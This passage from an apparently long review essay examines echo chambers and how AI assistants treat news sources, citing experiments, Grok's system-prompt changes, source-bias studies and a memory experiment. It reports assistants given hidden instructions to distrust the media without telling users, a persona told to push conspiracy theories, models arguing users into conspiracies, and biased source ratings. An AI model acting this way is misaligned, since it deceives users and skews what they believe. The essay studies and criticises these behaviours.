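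Trust can also rise. The most direct test of Nguyen's prediction is *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy* (Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in Türkiye that began with 4,720 people. The researchers assigned supporters of the ruling party to outlets critical of the government, and the party's opponents to pro-government outlets. For seven months, participants followed their outlet on social media, received its headlines weekly through an app, and could earn rewards in monthly quizzes about its stories.

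By the end, government supporters' trust in the critical outlets, relative to pro-government ones, had risen by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 10% of the others. Opponents' relative trust in pro-government outlets rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Strong partisans changed about as much as weak ones. The effects were similar in size at least a year after the rewards stopped, though fewer than half of the participants answered the last survey.

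Here, exposure alone did weaken distrust. But greater trust isn't always an improvement, because an outlet can win over its critics without deserving to. The Turkish government has a great deal of influence over the media, and people who followed the pro-government outlets became more satisfied with how democracy worked in Türkiye.

| Experiment | What people saw | Effect on opinions | Effect on trust in news sources |
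|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | The other party's messages, one month | Republicans more conservative | Not measured |
| Broockman and Kalla | CNN instead of Fox, four weeks | Moved, then faded within two months | Fox rated lower, CNN no higher |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded posts, three months | None detected | Not among the main outcomes |
| Guess and colleagues | More Fox or *HuffPost*, one month | Little | Trust in mainstream media fell |
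| Bowles and colleagues | The other side's outlets, seven months | Moved towards the other side | Trust in those outlets rose |

The Turkish participants may have softened while Bail and colleagues' Republicans hardened because the two groups saw different content. *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* (Peterson and Kagalwala, 2021) found that Americans are hostile to partisan outlets they rarely encounter and are often wrong about what these outlets are like. *Challenging Stereotypes* (Jo, 2021) summarises Peterson and Kagalwala's three experiments with stories from Fox and the *Huffington Post*. Neutral political stories, and stories about sport, travel or the arts, made people less hostile to the other side's outlet. Political stories that attacked the reader's own side had little effect.

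Bowles and colleagues classed 75% of the articles from pro-government outlets and 64% of those from critical outlets as neutral, whereas Bail and colleagues' automated accounts passed on messages from politicians and campaigners. This could plausibly explain the different results, but the two experiments differ in many other ways, so it is only a guess. It fits Collins and colleagues' finding that people trust a speaker more after he says something they already expect. If it is right, Ben might learn more from the paper's accurate football results than from another article about lead.

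Shorter experiments give mixed results. In *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (2025), Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak asked people in France and Germany to follow two news accounts for two weeks, and their trust in the news rose by 0.13 points on a six-point scale. However, the researchers had chosen outlets that most people already trusted, so the experiment was closer to a test of a bubble than of an echo chamber. In *Partisan media effects beyond one-shot experimental designs* (2022), a week of news that featured the other side's outlets led Democrats to see Fox as less unfair, but did not change what Republicans thought of the left-leaning channel MSNBC.

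### The backfire effect

Psychology research once supported Nguyen's warning that exposure can make matters worse. In 2005 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had people read a correction of the claim that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq. Conservatives who read it believed the claim more strongly, a result that became known as the backfire effect. But *Processing political misinformation* reports that the same researchers did not find the effect when they tried again in 2006. The paper's own two experiments found no backfire either, and people believed false claims less after reading an explanation than before.

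Psychologists had also suspected that correcting a myth could spread it by making it more familiar. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* traces this idea to a single clear demonstration, in an unpublished manuscript about a flu vaccine leaflet. A later vaccine experiment seemed to confirm it, but *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated that experiment with more reliable measures and did not reproduce the result.

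Familiarity has nothing to do with distrust, so those failures are weak evidence about echo chambers. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) is more relevant. Corrections did not backfire in its first two experiments. The third found signs of backfire among people with reason to be sceptical of the correction, but on only one of two measures. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* also reports that people rarely moved in the opposite direction after seeing extreme websites from the other side.

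Corrections don't generally backfire. They may still backfire for people who think the source is working against them, as Pizzagate believers thought the press was. There is little evidence for this, and the experiments have included few such people.

### Conversations between AI and conspiracy believers

Conspiracy believers ought to be hard to persuade, because many can explain away whatever they hear. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model.

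Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. Roughly a quarter of the believers ended up on the doubting side of the scale. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims made by the model as true and one as misleading.

Conversations with an AI may reduce conspiracy beliefs because believers see a machine as neutral, with no stake in the cover-up. Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*. They told some of their 955 participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a human expert. The conversations reduced belief in both groups, with no significant difference between them, so participants didn't need to think they were talking to a neutral machine for the conversations to work.

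The evidence seems to matter more. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the model's instructions, and the effect disappeared when they told the model to persuade people without using facts. A general article debunking a theory can miss the detail that a particular believer finds convincing, but the model could answer it directly.

But believers could not have checked most of these facts during a short conversation, so the evidence worked only because they trusted the model somewhat. The model's specific answers may also have increased that trust. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of trust, and the same combination of specific answers and trust can mislead people.

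In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 participants each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued either for the theory or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version did nearly the same. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also trusted AI more afterward than those who heard the case against. A further conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to create them.

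Together, these experiments make it hard to argue that conspiracy believers ignore evidence. But they don't show that evidence overcomes the distrust in an echo chamber, because few communities had yet taught their members to distrust AI models, and an unnamed human expert isn't a discredited source either. A Pizzagate believer might have listened to GPT-4 Turbo and still dismissed the same facts from the *New York Times*. If a community began warning its members that AI models were part of the conspiracy, the conversations might lose their effect.

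### The social epistemic reboot

Nguyen's own remedy is what he calls a social epistemic reboot. He starts from Kelly's principle that the order of evidence shouldn't matter. Someone who grows up in an echo chamber learns its beliefs first and then uses them to judge everyone else. To undo this head start, she would have to suspend all her beliefs, especially those about whom to trust, and begin again by giving every source the same tentative trust. She wouldn't need to find a source that the community hasn't discredited.

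Nguyen models the reboot on Descartes, who resolved to discard everything he had learned since childhood and rebuild his knowledge from what was certain. Descartes meant to rely on nobody else. Nguyen thinks that is impossible, so he allows the person rebooting to believe what people tell her until she finds a reason not to. She has to discard all her beliefs at once because, if she re-examined them one at a time, each would seem sound in light of the others.

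An insider has little reason to try a reboot. It would make sense only if she suspected that her beliefs were wrong as a whole, and they already neatly explain everything outsiders say. Nguyen also admits that it may be psychologically impossible, or more than anyone could reasonably ask.

A reboot could also fail even if someone carried it out. A person who trusts everyone equally will be guided by the people she hears from most, and an insider mostly hears from other insiders. Besides changing her beliefs, she would need to spend more time with outsiders.

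### Derek Black

Nguyen's example of a successful escape is Derek Black, whose father was a neo-Nazi and raised Black to lead the movement. As a teenager, Black was a star of white nationalist talk radio. Almost everyone at college shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, invited Black to his Shabbat dinners. Stevenson was consistently kind and slowly won Black's trust. Black eventually left the movement, spent years catching up on everything from Arabic literature to mainstream news, and now speaks publicly against Nazism.

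In Nguyen's view, the turning point came when an outsider gained Black's trust. Nguyen concludes that people who want to free others from an echo chamber should repair trust before offering facts. Stevenson was an unlikely person to gain that trust, since he was Jewish and neo-Nazis hate Jews. But Black saw Stevenson's kindness for himself at the dinners, and the movement's warnings could discredit what Jewish people said more easily than what Black saw. A determined insider could still have called the dinners a trick.

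Black's is a single case, so it can't show how often friendship works. Nguyen chose it because it succeeded, and other things happened to Black at the same time, including the shunning and the move to college. The Turkish experiment suggests that trust can grow without a friend or a complete change of beliefs, although its participants changed far less than Black did.

Friendships form slowly, and nobody can arrange them for millions of people. Two studies tested an easier way to repair trust. In *Checking facts and fighting back*, people used an online news site for a week, and fact-checks raised their trust in mainstream media only when the site also carried opinion pieces defending journalism. *Restoring trust in truth-seekers* found that editorials defending the impartiality of journalists and the justice system increased trust in mainstream news. The effects were fairly small, but they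 support Nguyen's view that corrections work better when someone also addresses the distrust.

### The child raised inside

How people came to be in an echo chamber partly determines whether they deserve blame for staying. Nguyen thinks people in bubbles are usually at fault, because they could easily look at other sources. He also blames adults who abandon a wide range of sources for the comfort of belonging. But he imagines a child whose parents, relatives and teachers all belong to an echo chamber. The child reasonably trusts them, and by the time she meets outsiders as a teenager, she has learned to discredit them all.

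This teenager may be curious and hard-working. She seeks out new sources, checks experts' credentials and trusts her theories more when their predictions come true. These habits would lead her towards the truth elsewhere, but in the echo chamber each one takes her further from it. Nguyen therefore puts much of the responsibility on the community rather than on her.

Nguyen contrasts her with Oliver, an example invented by the philosopher Quassim Cassam. Oliver believes that the destruction of the World Trade Center in 2001 was an inside job, and he cites many conspiracy websites. Cassam attributes this belief to Oliver's character, calling him "gullible, cynical, and prejudiced". Nguyen accepts that such vices can produce such beliefs, but he objects that good habits in a bad environment can produce them too.

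Cassam and Nguyen disagree less about blame than it first appears. Cassam separates being responsible for a belief from being blameworthy for it, and allows that Oliver might not deserve blame for vices he picked up as a child. But he still traces the belief to a fault in Oliver, whereas Nguyen says there need not be one. One could decide between them in a particular case by asking what the person would have believed after an ordinary upbringing. The teenager would probably have been well informed. Oliver, if Cassam is right about him, would have found some other bad theory. Black seems more like the teenager, because he later explored the outside world with an open mind.

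However, the teenager is blameless only while, given her distrust of outsiders, nothing she encounters should make her doubt the community. Suppose she is 99% sure of the community's main belief and thinks outsiders are right 55% of the time. Then 23 independent outsiders who contradict it should bring her confidence below 50%. A teenager as curious as Nguyen's would meet that many in a few weeks. She can stay as confident as before only if she treats what outsiders say as no evidence. If she thinks they are all repeating one lie, they count as a single source, and her confidence should fall only to 98.8%.

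Some communities teach that outsiders are worthless or conspiring together, and a child can't be blamed for believing it. But as she grows up, she will meet outsiders who disagree among themselves or admit things that hurt their own side. Both would be unlikely if outsiders were conspiring. If she sees this repeatedly and never wonders about it, she is partly to blame.

### Whether echo chambers resist outside evidence

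The arithmetic for the teenager also shows that exposure is useless only if people distrust a source completely, and harmful only if they treat what it says as evidence of the opposite. Nguyen's strong claim holds only if people have one of these attitudes, and most of the partisans in these experiments had neither. They accepted some of what CNN told them, and in Türkiye they came to trust outlets from the other side. The strong claim is therefore false as a general account of people who distrust the opposing media.

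Nguyen's claim could still be true of the most committed groups. Someone who thinks CNN is run by child traffickers is unlikely to accept $15 an hour to watch it, so experiments with volunteers will tend to miss the people Nguyen has most in mind. For everyone else, the evidence better fits the weaker claim that distrust makes outside reports count for less, and that what people learn from them soon fades if they go back to relying only on insiders.

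## What AI assistants are told, and tell users, about sources

Much of the evidence about how AI assistants treat sources does not concern advance warnings. Suppose a newspaper has reported on Ana's water, and she asks an assistant whether the water is safe. The assistant's developer may have instructed it to distrust the newspaper. The assistant may leave the newspaper's report out of its answer, with or without instructions to do so. Or it may tell Ana that the newspaper is unreliable.

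Only the last statement, made to Ana, is an advance warning. A developer's instruction can lead to an omission, a warning, or neither if the instruction hardly affects the model's answers.

### Grok's changing instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok on Musk's social network, X. For a time xAI published Grok's system prompts, so outsiders could compare one version with the next.

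In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI removed the line after people complained. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved. He was glad that xAI kept its prompts open.

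Publishing the prompt exposed the problem, which would have been hard to spot from Grok's answers. A user who asked who spreads misinformation might have received a list without Musk or Trump, and no hint that Grok had discarded the sources that named them. That omission would not have made the user any more distrustful of those sources.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI warned Grok in May not to defer automatically to mainstream authorities or media. The advice is defensible, since a model could follow it and still accept a newspaper's report after checking it. But it singles out mainstream sources for suspicion, when bloggers and politicians deserve no more automatic deference than newspapers do.

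The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes what happened next. In June, a user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had said that violence by right-wing Americans tends to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. In early July, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, copied out the passage, in which xAI also told Grok, "No need to repeat this to the user."

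The word "subjective" limits the instruction, and an opinion column is one-sided almost by definition. But Grok was told to assume bias without checking the record of the paper or the columnist, and without telling users. If it followed the instruction exactly, its answers gave less weight to part of the press, and users couldn't correct for this because they didn't know about it. On the other hand, because Grok didn't mention the assumption, it would not have taught users to distrust newspapers.

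On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison first guessed that the new lines had caused this, including one that encouraged politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI investigated and blamed different instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Willison could not find the line about offending people in any system prompt that xAI had published, so outsiders who had read those prompts had not seen everything that shaped Grok's answers.

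The Decoder reports that on 11 July xAI instructed Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and four days later restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. Willison records two other changes from that week. Grok had been searching X for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own and so looked for its maker's, and told it to rely on independent analysis instead. Grok had also searched the web when users asked for its surname and found jokes about MechaHitler, so xAI told it that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" on questions about its own identity, behaviour or preferences.

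The instruction about Grok's identity comes closest to the distrust of outsiders that defines an echo chamber. It makes sense for questions about Grok's surname, because Grok has none for strangers on the internet to know. But it also covers Grok's behaviour, and outsiders may well know more about that than the model does. A journalist who had documented a fault in Grok would count as a third party, and Grok could dismiss the report for that reason alone.

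xAI has also written a prompt whose purpose was to change what users believe. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found one character that xAI had instructed to convince people of conspiracy theories, such as that a secret global cabal controls the world. A user who picks such a character may take it as a joke, but somebody who already half believes in the cabal may not.

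The *New York Times* tested how the changes to the main prompt affected Grok's answers. According to The Decoder, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but under the July prompt it said the left had been. By 11 July, its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly on government and the economy, though it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A business version of Grok without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

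The comparison is good evidence that xAI's instructions changed Grok's political answers. It doesn't isolate the effect of the line about the media, because xAI changed other lines too. The questions were about politics rather than newspapers, so the answers can't show how often Grok told users to distrust the press.

Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the system prompts of its chat products. If so, the public can't check whether xAI still gives Grok the July 2025 lines about sources, or similar ones.

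### How models rate news sources

A model can also distrust a source because of what it learned in training, without being told to. In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave the homepages of 2,302 news sites to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 3.1, and asked whether each site was reliable. All three models are now well out of date. The researchers compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites on criteria such as editorial standards, corrections and transparency.

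The models flagged between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rates unreliable. They did worse on the reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 33% of them. That would be a serious fault in an assistant that warned people about sources. Suppose 90 of every 100 sites that Ana comes across are reliable. GPT-4o mini would flag about 30 of those. Even if it also flagged all ten unreliable sites, about three-quarters of its warnings would be about reliable ones. It might have done better with more information, because a homepage shows little about how a newspaper handles its mistakes.

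All three models also flagged reliable right-leaning sites as unreliable substantially more often than reliable sites of the centre or left. When Loru and colleagues asked the models which words on a homepage had determined their ratings, they often listed "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state" for unreliable sites. A careful conservative paper uses some of the same vocabulary as a careless one, so the models may have marked reliable sites down for words they share with unreliable ones.

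NewsGuard's ratings are opinions, so a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. But Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that reputation had a strong effect without relying on anyone's ratings. They tested twelve models, most of them small and none recent, from six developers. In one experiment, the models read three articles about the same event, from outlets on the left, centre and right, and chose one. Khan and colleagues repeated this for 3,855 events, sometimes hiding the outlets' names and sometimes swapping them.

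The outlets' names made a large difference. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they still favoured those names when Khan and colleagues attached them to articles from right-leaning outlets.

Some of these preferences are reasonable. A newspaper's name is evidence about things its article doesn't show, such as whether an editor checked the facts. The models also took account of subject matter, as a sensible reader would. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the paper was about health, but only 19% when it was about computer vision. Other preferences are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% under its username on X. Some models preferred outlets with more followers, and others preferred outlets with fewer.

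Telling the models not to favour any source barely helped, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist sources. Instructions worked well in another experiment, where the models chose between Amazon sellers. Telling GPT-4.1 Nano to care about price increased how often it chose the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%. Khan and colleagues point out that steering a model towards something differs from asking it to ignore a preference it already has. If the same holds for newspapers, a developer could find it easier to make a model distrust a source, by adding a line to the system prompt, than to remove distrust it already has.

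A developer can't find out about these preferences just by asking the models, either. When Khan and colleagues asked models which outlets they preferred, the rankings often differed from those implied by the models' choices. An assistant that gives Ana a balanced opinion of a newspaper might still pass over that newspaper's articles when it searches.

### The same text under a different author

Being told who wrote an article may affect a model's judgment of it, even when the article contains its whole argument. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. The same four models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten conditions. These included naming no author and attributing the statement to "a person", to a person from one of three named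 countries, or to one of various AI models.

With no author named, average agreement between any two models was above 90%. All four models agreed less with statements when the named author was "a person from China". For statements about politics and international relations, agreement fell by 24 points in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 14 in Grok 2 and by 3 in OpenAI's o3-mini. A fall of 4.5 points in the French model Mistral could have been due to chance.

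DeepSeek's ratings of a statement supporting Taiwan's independence reflected something other than ordinary distrust of the author. Its agreement was 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as being from China. The reason it gave for the 0% was that a Chinese person should accept that Taiwan belongs to China, not that the author was dishonest or badly informed. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements by Chinese authors than with unsigned ones.

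Ana was right to weigh Jones's word by his reliability, because his word was all she had. Germani and Spitale's models were given the entire statement, and naming a different author did not change its content. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, an article about the study, suggests that users run the same check by asking an assistant to assess a text twice, once with the source and once without.

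These experiments measured ratings and choices that researchers asked models for. They show that models could give users unfair warnings about sources, but not how often they do.

### Chinese assistants and foreign reporting

Some Chinese assistants attack outside reporting in their answers to users. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie. Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region, "baseless speculation". It described the camps as vocational training centres, the Chinese government's term. Ernie dismissed investigations by numerous media and human rights groups as "rumours".

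Ernie's answer denies the claim and also dismisses the work of a whole set of organisations, which comes close to source discrediting. But a few striking answers don't show how often Chinese assistants reply this way.

Larger tests suggest that refusing to answer is the more common problem. Lin and Blachez (2026) examined seven Chinese chatbots for NewsGuard and found that they failed to debunk false claims favourable to China 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the gap arose because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects Beijing considers sensitive. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models with 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of requests involving the critical claims. For Kimi K3,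 from the Chinese company Moonshot, the drop was 64 percentage points, and Moonshot's own filter blocked 55 of 200 prompts. Ten of the 19 models showed drops of less than 10 points.

A refusal withholds information but gives the user no new reason to distrust other sources. It is also easy to notice, so she may well look elsewhere. An evasive or slanted answer is harder to notice. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that researchers at the China Media Project got Qwen3 to describe the guidelines it followed on China's reputation, one of which was to be positive. Models can fabricate such descriptions, so this is weaker evidence than a published prompt.

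Western assistants have this problem too. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and found they were more than twice as likely to refuse requests to criticise a government if it restricted political speech. Fortune also describes a study in *Nature*, which found that Chinese state media enters models' training data and can influence their answers about China. The researchers worry that this separates statements from their sources. Someone reading a Chinese state newspaper can take its ownership into account, but not if an assistant repeats the newspaper's claims as its own.

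### Answers that warn too little

NewsGuard documented a similar loss in September 2026, before the American midterm elections. Its analysts chose twelve partisan websites, six on the left and six on the right, that pose as independent local newspapers. Journalists call such sites "pink slime". The analysts asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that the sites had covered. The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 81 of their 168 answers (48.2%), and just one answer mentioned that a site was partisan. The analysts described the results in *Politico*, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the figures.

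| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 |
| Copilot | 13 |
| Perplexity | 13 |
| Claude | 12 |
| Gemini | 10 |
| Meta AI | 9 |
| Grok | 7 |

In 13 of the 168 answers, such sites were the only sources the chatbot cited in its text. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts thought this might be because the left-leaning sites published far more often, rather than because the chatbots were biased.

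A name and a link may not be enough for a reader to judge these sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives an example from Alaska. The *Alaska Independent* belongs to American Independent Media, and the *Alaska Navigator* belongs to One Nation, which is aligned with the Republicans. The *Juneau Independent*, a local paper with no connection to the *Alaska Independent*, had to explain who was behind the two sites. An assistant could have told voters this in a sentence.

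The 48.2% doesn't apply to election questions in general, because the analysts chose questions about topics the partisan sites had covered. They also counted citations rather than errors, and a partisan site can report a candidate's voting record accurately. Neither point excuses the missing labels, because users most need to be told about an owner's politics when the site hides them.

NewsGuard also has a financial interest in the problem it found. Novaknown notes that it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. This interest is a good reason for someone else to repeat the audit, but it is weak evidence that the figures are wrong, because outsiders can put similar questions to the same chatbots and count the citations.

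NewsGuard had also taken part in a test in which the chatbots did well. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), it supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, and asked six chatbots with web access all 30. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six pointed out the mistake.

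On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. The first page of results from ordinary search engines failed to challenge a story more often than the chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries shown above search results. Google objected that the questions were unlike normal use and that many of the answers counted as failures still gave helpful context.

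ChatGPT gave a useful warning when the researchers asked how many people in Taiwan had signed an online petition calling for the president to resign. It wrote that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from publicly audited data. The warning was limited to one number, gave a reason, and made clear what better evidence would look like, so it meets most of the tests for a warning that leaves room for correction.

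Meta AI handled a similar problem badly. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. A reader who got that far would have known to doubt the story but might also have blamed *Le Point* for it.

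The chatbots may have done better on foreign propaganda than on local elections because they could pass NPR's test by finding out that a story was false, and they could often find someone who had already said so. To label a pink slime site, a chatbot would have needed to look into the publisher, even if the article was accurate. The *Alaska Independent*'s website was registered only in May 2026, so there was little to find about it. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

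None of these studies counted how often assistants tell users, without being asked, to distrust a whole class of sources such as "the mainstream media", so they can't show whether such warnings are rare. To find out, researchers would need to collect a large sample of answers to ordinary questions and record every remark about a source, how widely it applied, and whether the user had invited it. They would also need to vary the information the assistant has about the user, because the user's saved opinion of a newspaper might change the answer.

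### What developers and governments require

Developers' public rules cover choosing good sources more than warning users about bad ones. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. When NPR asked about its test, the company pointed to an instruction in the Model Spec to focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources". An assistant could follow that rule by never mentioning a bad source. That may be the best course when a better source exists, but it doesn't help a user who has already seen the bad one and wants to know whether to believe it.

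Anthropic's description of Claude comes closer to a rule about warning users. A spokesperson told NPR that the company designs Claude to note when sources "may conflict or carry a particular viewpoint". In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic also asks Claude to be even-handed on political subjects and sceptical of unreliable websites. The instruction about websites concerns Claude's own reasoning, so it leads to a warning only if Claude explains its scepticism to the user.

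Neither company's rules ensured that its assistant labelled the partisan sites in NewsGuard's audit. ChatGPT cited them in 17 answers and Claude in 12, and at most one of those 29 answers mentioned the partisanship. NPR also found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a false story than when it succeeded.

A developer's rules about sources face a harder test when the story involves the developer. Willison quotes a part of Claude Opus 5's August 2026 system prompt that concerns export controls and a suspension that affected Anthropic. Claude is to confirm the suspension, describe the controls fairly and accurately without offering opinions, and refer users to a linked statement for anything further. If it can search, it is also to look for newer information, and if it can't, it is to suggest Anthropic's website. These instructions are far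 from telling a model that outsiders can't be trusted, and a model whose training ended before the events needs some source for them. But a user who wants an independent account will need to look beyond the company's version.

xAI's published instructions differ from both in naming the media as a group to be wary of. The instruction from July 2025 to rely on independent analysis instead of Musk's opinions is a better rule, because it removes a bias in the developer's favour. It also sits oddly beside the instruction to distrust third parties who write about Grok.

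In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Because the order covers federal purchases, it doesn't directly apply to the assistants that the public uses.

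The order makes an exception for judgements that users can see, but a hidden instruction would not qualify. If an agency bought a model whose developer had secretly told it to assume that the media are biased, the developer would have trouble calling the model neutral. Showing users the instruction would make it easier to defend under the order, but would not make the assumption about the media more accurate.

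Neutrality is hard to apply to warnings, because unreliable outlets may be more common on one side of politics than the other. If so, an assistant that held every outlet to the same standard would warn about one side more often, and critics could mistake this for partisanship. But the models in Loru and colleagues' study also flagged one side more often, partly because they misjudged reliable outlets. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to compare each warning with the outlet's record, because counting the warnings on each side isn't enough.

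## Assistants that adopt one user's distrust

An assistant can also pick up distrust of a source from its own user. Suppose Ben asks an assistant for help with a letter in March and mentions that the local newspaper makes things up. The assistant stores the remark and retrieves it in October, when he asks whether the town's water is safe. A search returns the newspaper's report of lead in the water, but the assistant leaves it out, or mentions it and adds that the paper may be unreliable. Ben has forgotten his remark, so if he sees the warning, he thinks a well-informed assistant has reached the same opinion of the paper on its own.

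This can happen without instructions from a developer like those xAI gave Grok. Ben treats the assistant's agreement as a second opinion when it is only repeating his own. Say he is 60% confident that the paper is dishonest. If the assistant judged the paper independently, and is right about newspapers 80% of the time, its agreement should raise his confidence to 86%. If it would have agreed with him whatever the paper's record, his confidence should stay at 60%. If his remark only partly influenced its answer, so that it would criticise a dishonest paper 80% of the time and an honest one 60% of the time, his confidence should rise to 67%.

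Ben can't tell which figure applies unless he knows how much his remark influenced the answer. Berkman Klein Center's *Your Chatbot has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* (2026) quotes the center's chief AI scientist, Josh Joseph, on a similar difficulty. Weeks after a user mentions money worries in passing, a chatbot steers her towards better-paid jobs instead of ones that would suit her, and she never learns why the advice seemed off.

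For Ben's distrust to grow in this way, the stored remark has to change which sources the assistant uses or how it describes them, and Ben has to take the result as confirmation. Researchers have tested the effect on the assistant more thoroughly than the effect on users.

### The TRACE experiment

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested whether a short note in an assistant's memory changes which sources the assistant cites. Hagar built a program, TRACE, that runs a model many times with the same tools and instructions while a researcher varies one component, here the memory.

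Hagar used five questions about the 2026 American midterm elections: what the consequences would be, whether fraud was likely to play a role, how voters could stay informed, whether there was recent news about the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, and which party would win the Senate. For each question, he fixed ten search results in advance. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones, as rated by AllSides, a company that classifies media bias. The tenth article promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. The models saw each article's title, web address and first 40 words, and could open the full text.

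There were ten memory conditions. In one, the assistant had no memory. In the others, its memory held one of these notes about the user:

- The user identifies as a Republican, or as a Democrat (two conditions).
- The user works as a college professor, a mostly Democratic occupation, or as a real estate broker, a mostly Republican one (two conditions).
- The user likes to read a named publisher from the left, the centre or the right (three conditions).
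- The user distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the election.
- The user keeps a houseplant on their desk.

The houseplant memory was a placebo, used to check whether any memory at all would change the answers. Hagar tested three OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra) and three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5). Each model answered each question ten times under each condition, for a total of 3,000 answers. He shuffled the search results, but matched each answer given with a memory to one given without a memory and with the results in the same order.

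A stated liking for a publisher had the largest effect. It raised the publisher's rate of appearing among the first three sources cited by 33 percentage points if the publisher was on the left or in the centre, and by 39 points if it was on the right. With a right-leaning publisher in memory, GPT-6 Luna's rate rose from 8% to 58%. The Claude models usually cited six or seven of the ten articles, so the preferred publisher mostly moved up the list. The OpenAI models cited about three, so they often cited a preferred publisher they would otherwise have left out.

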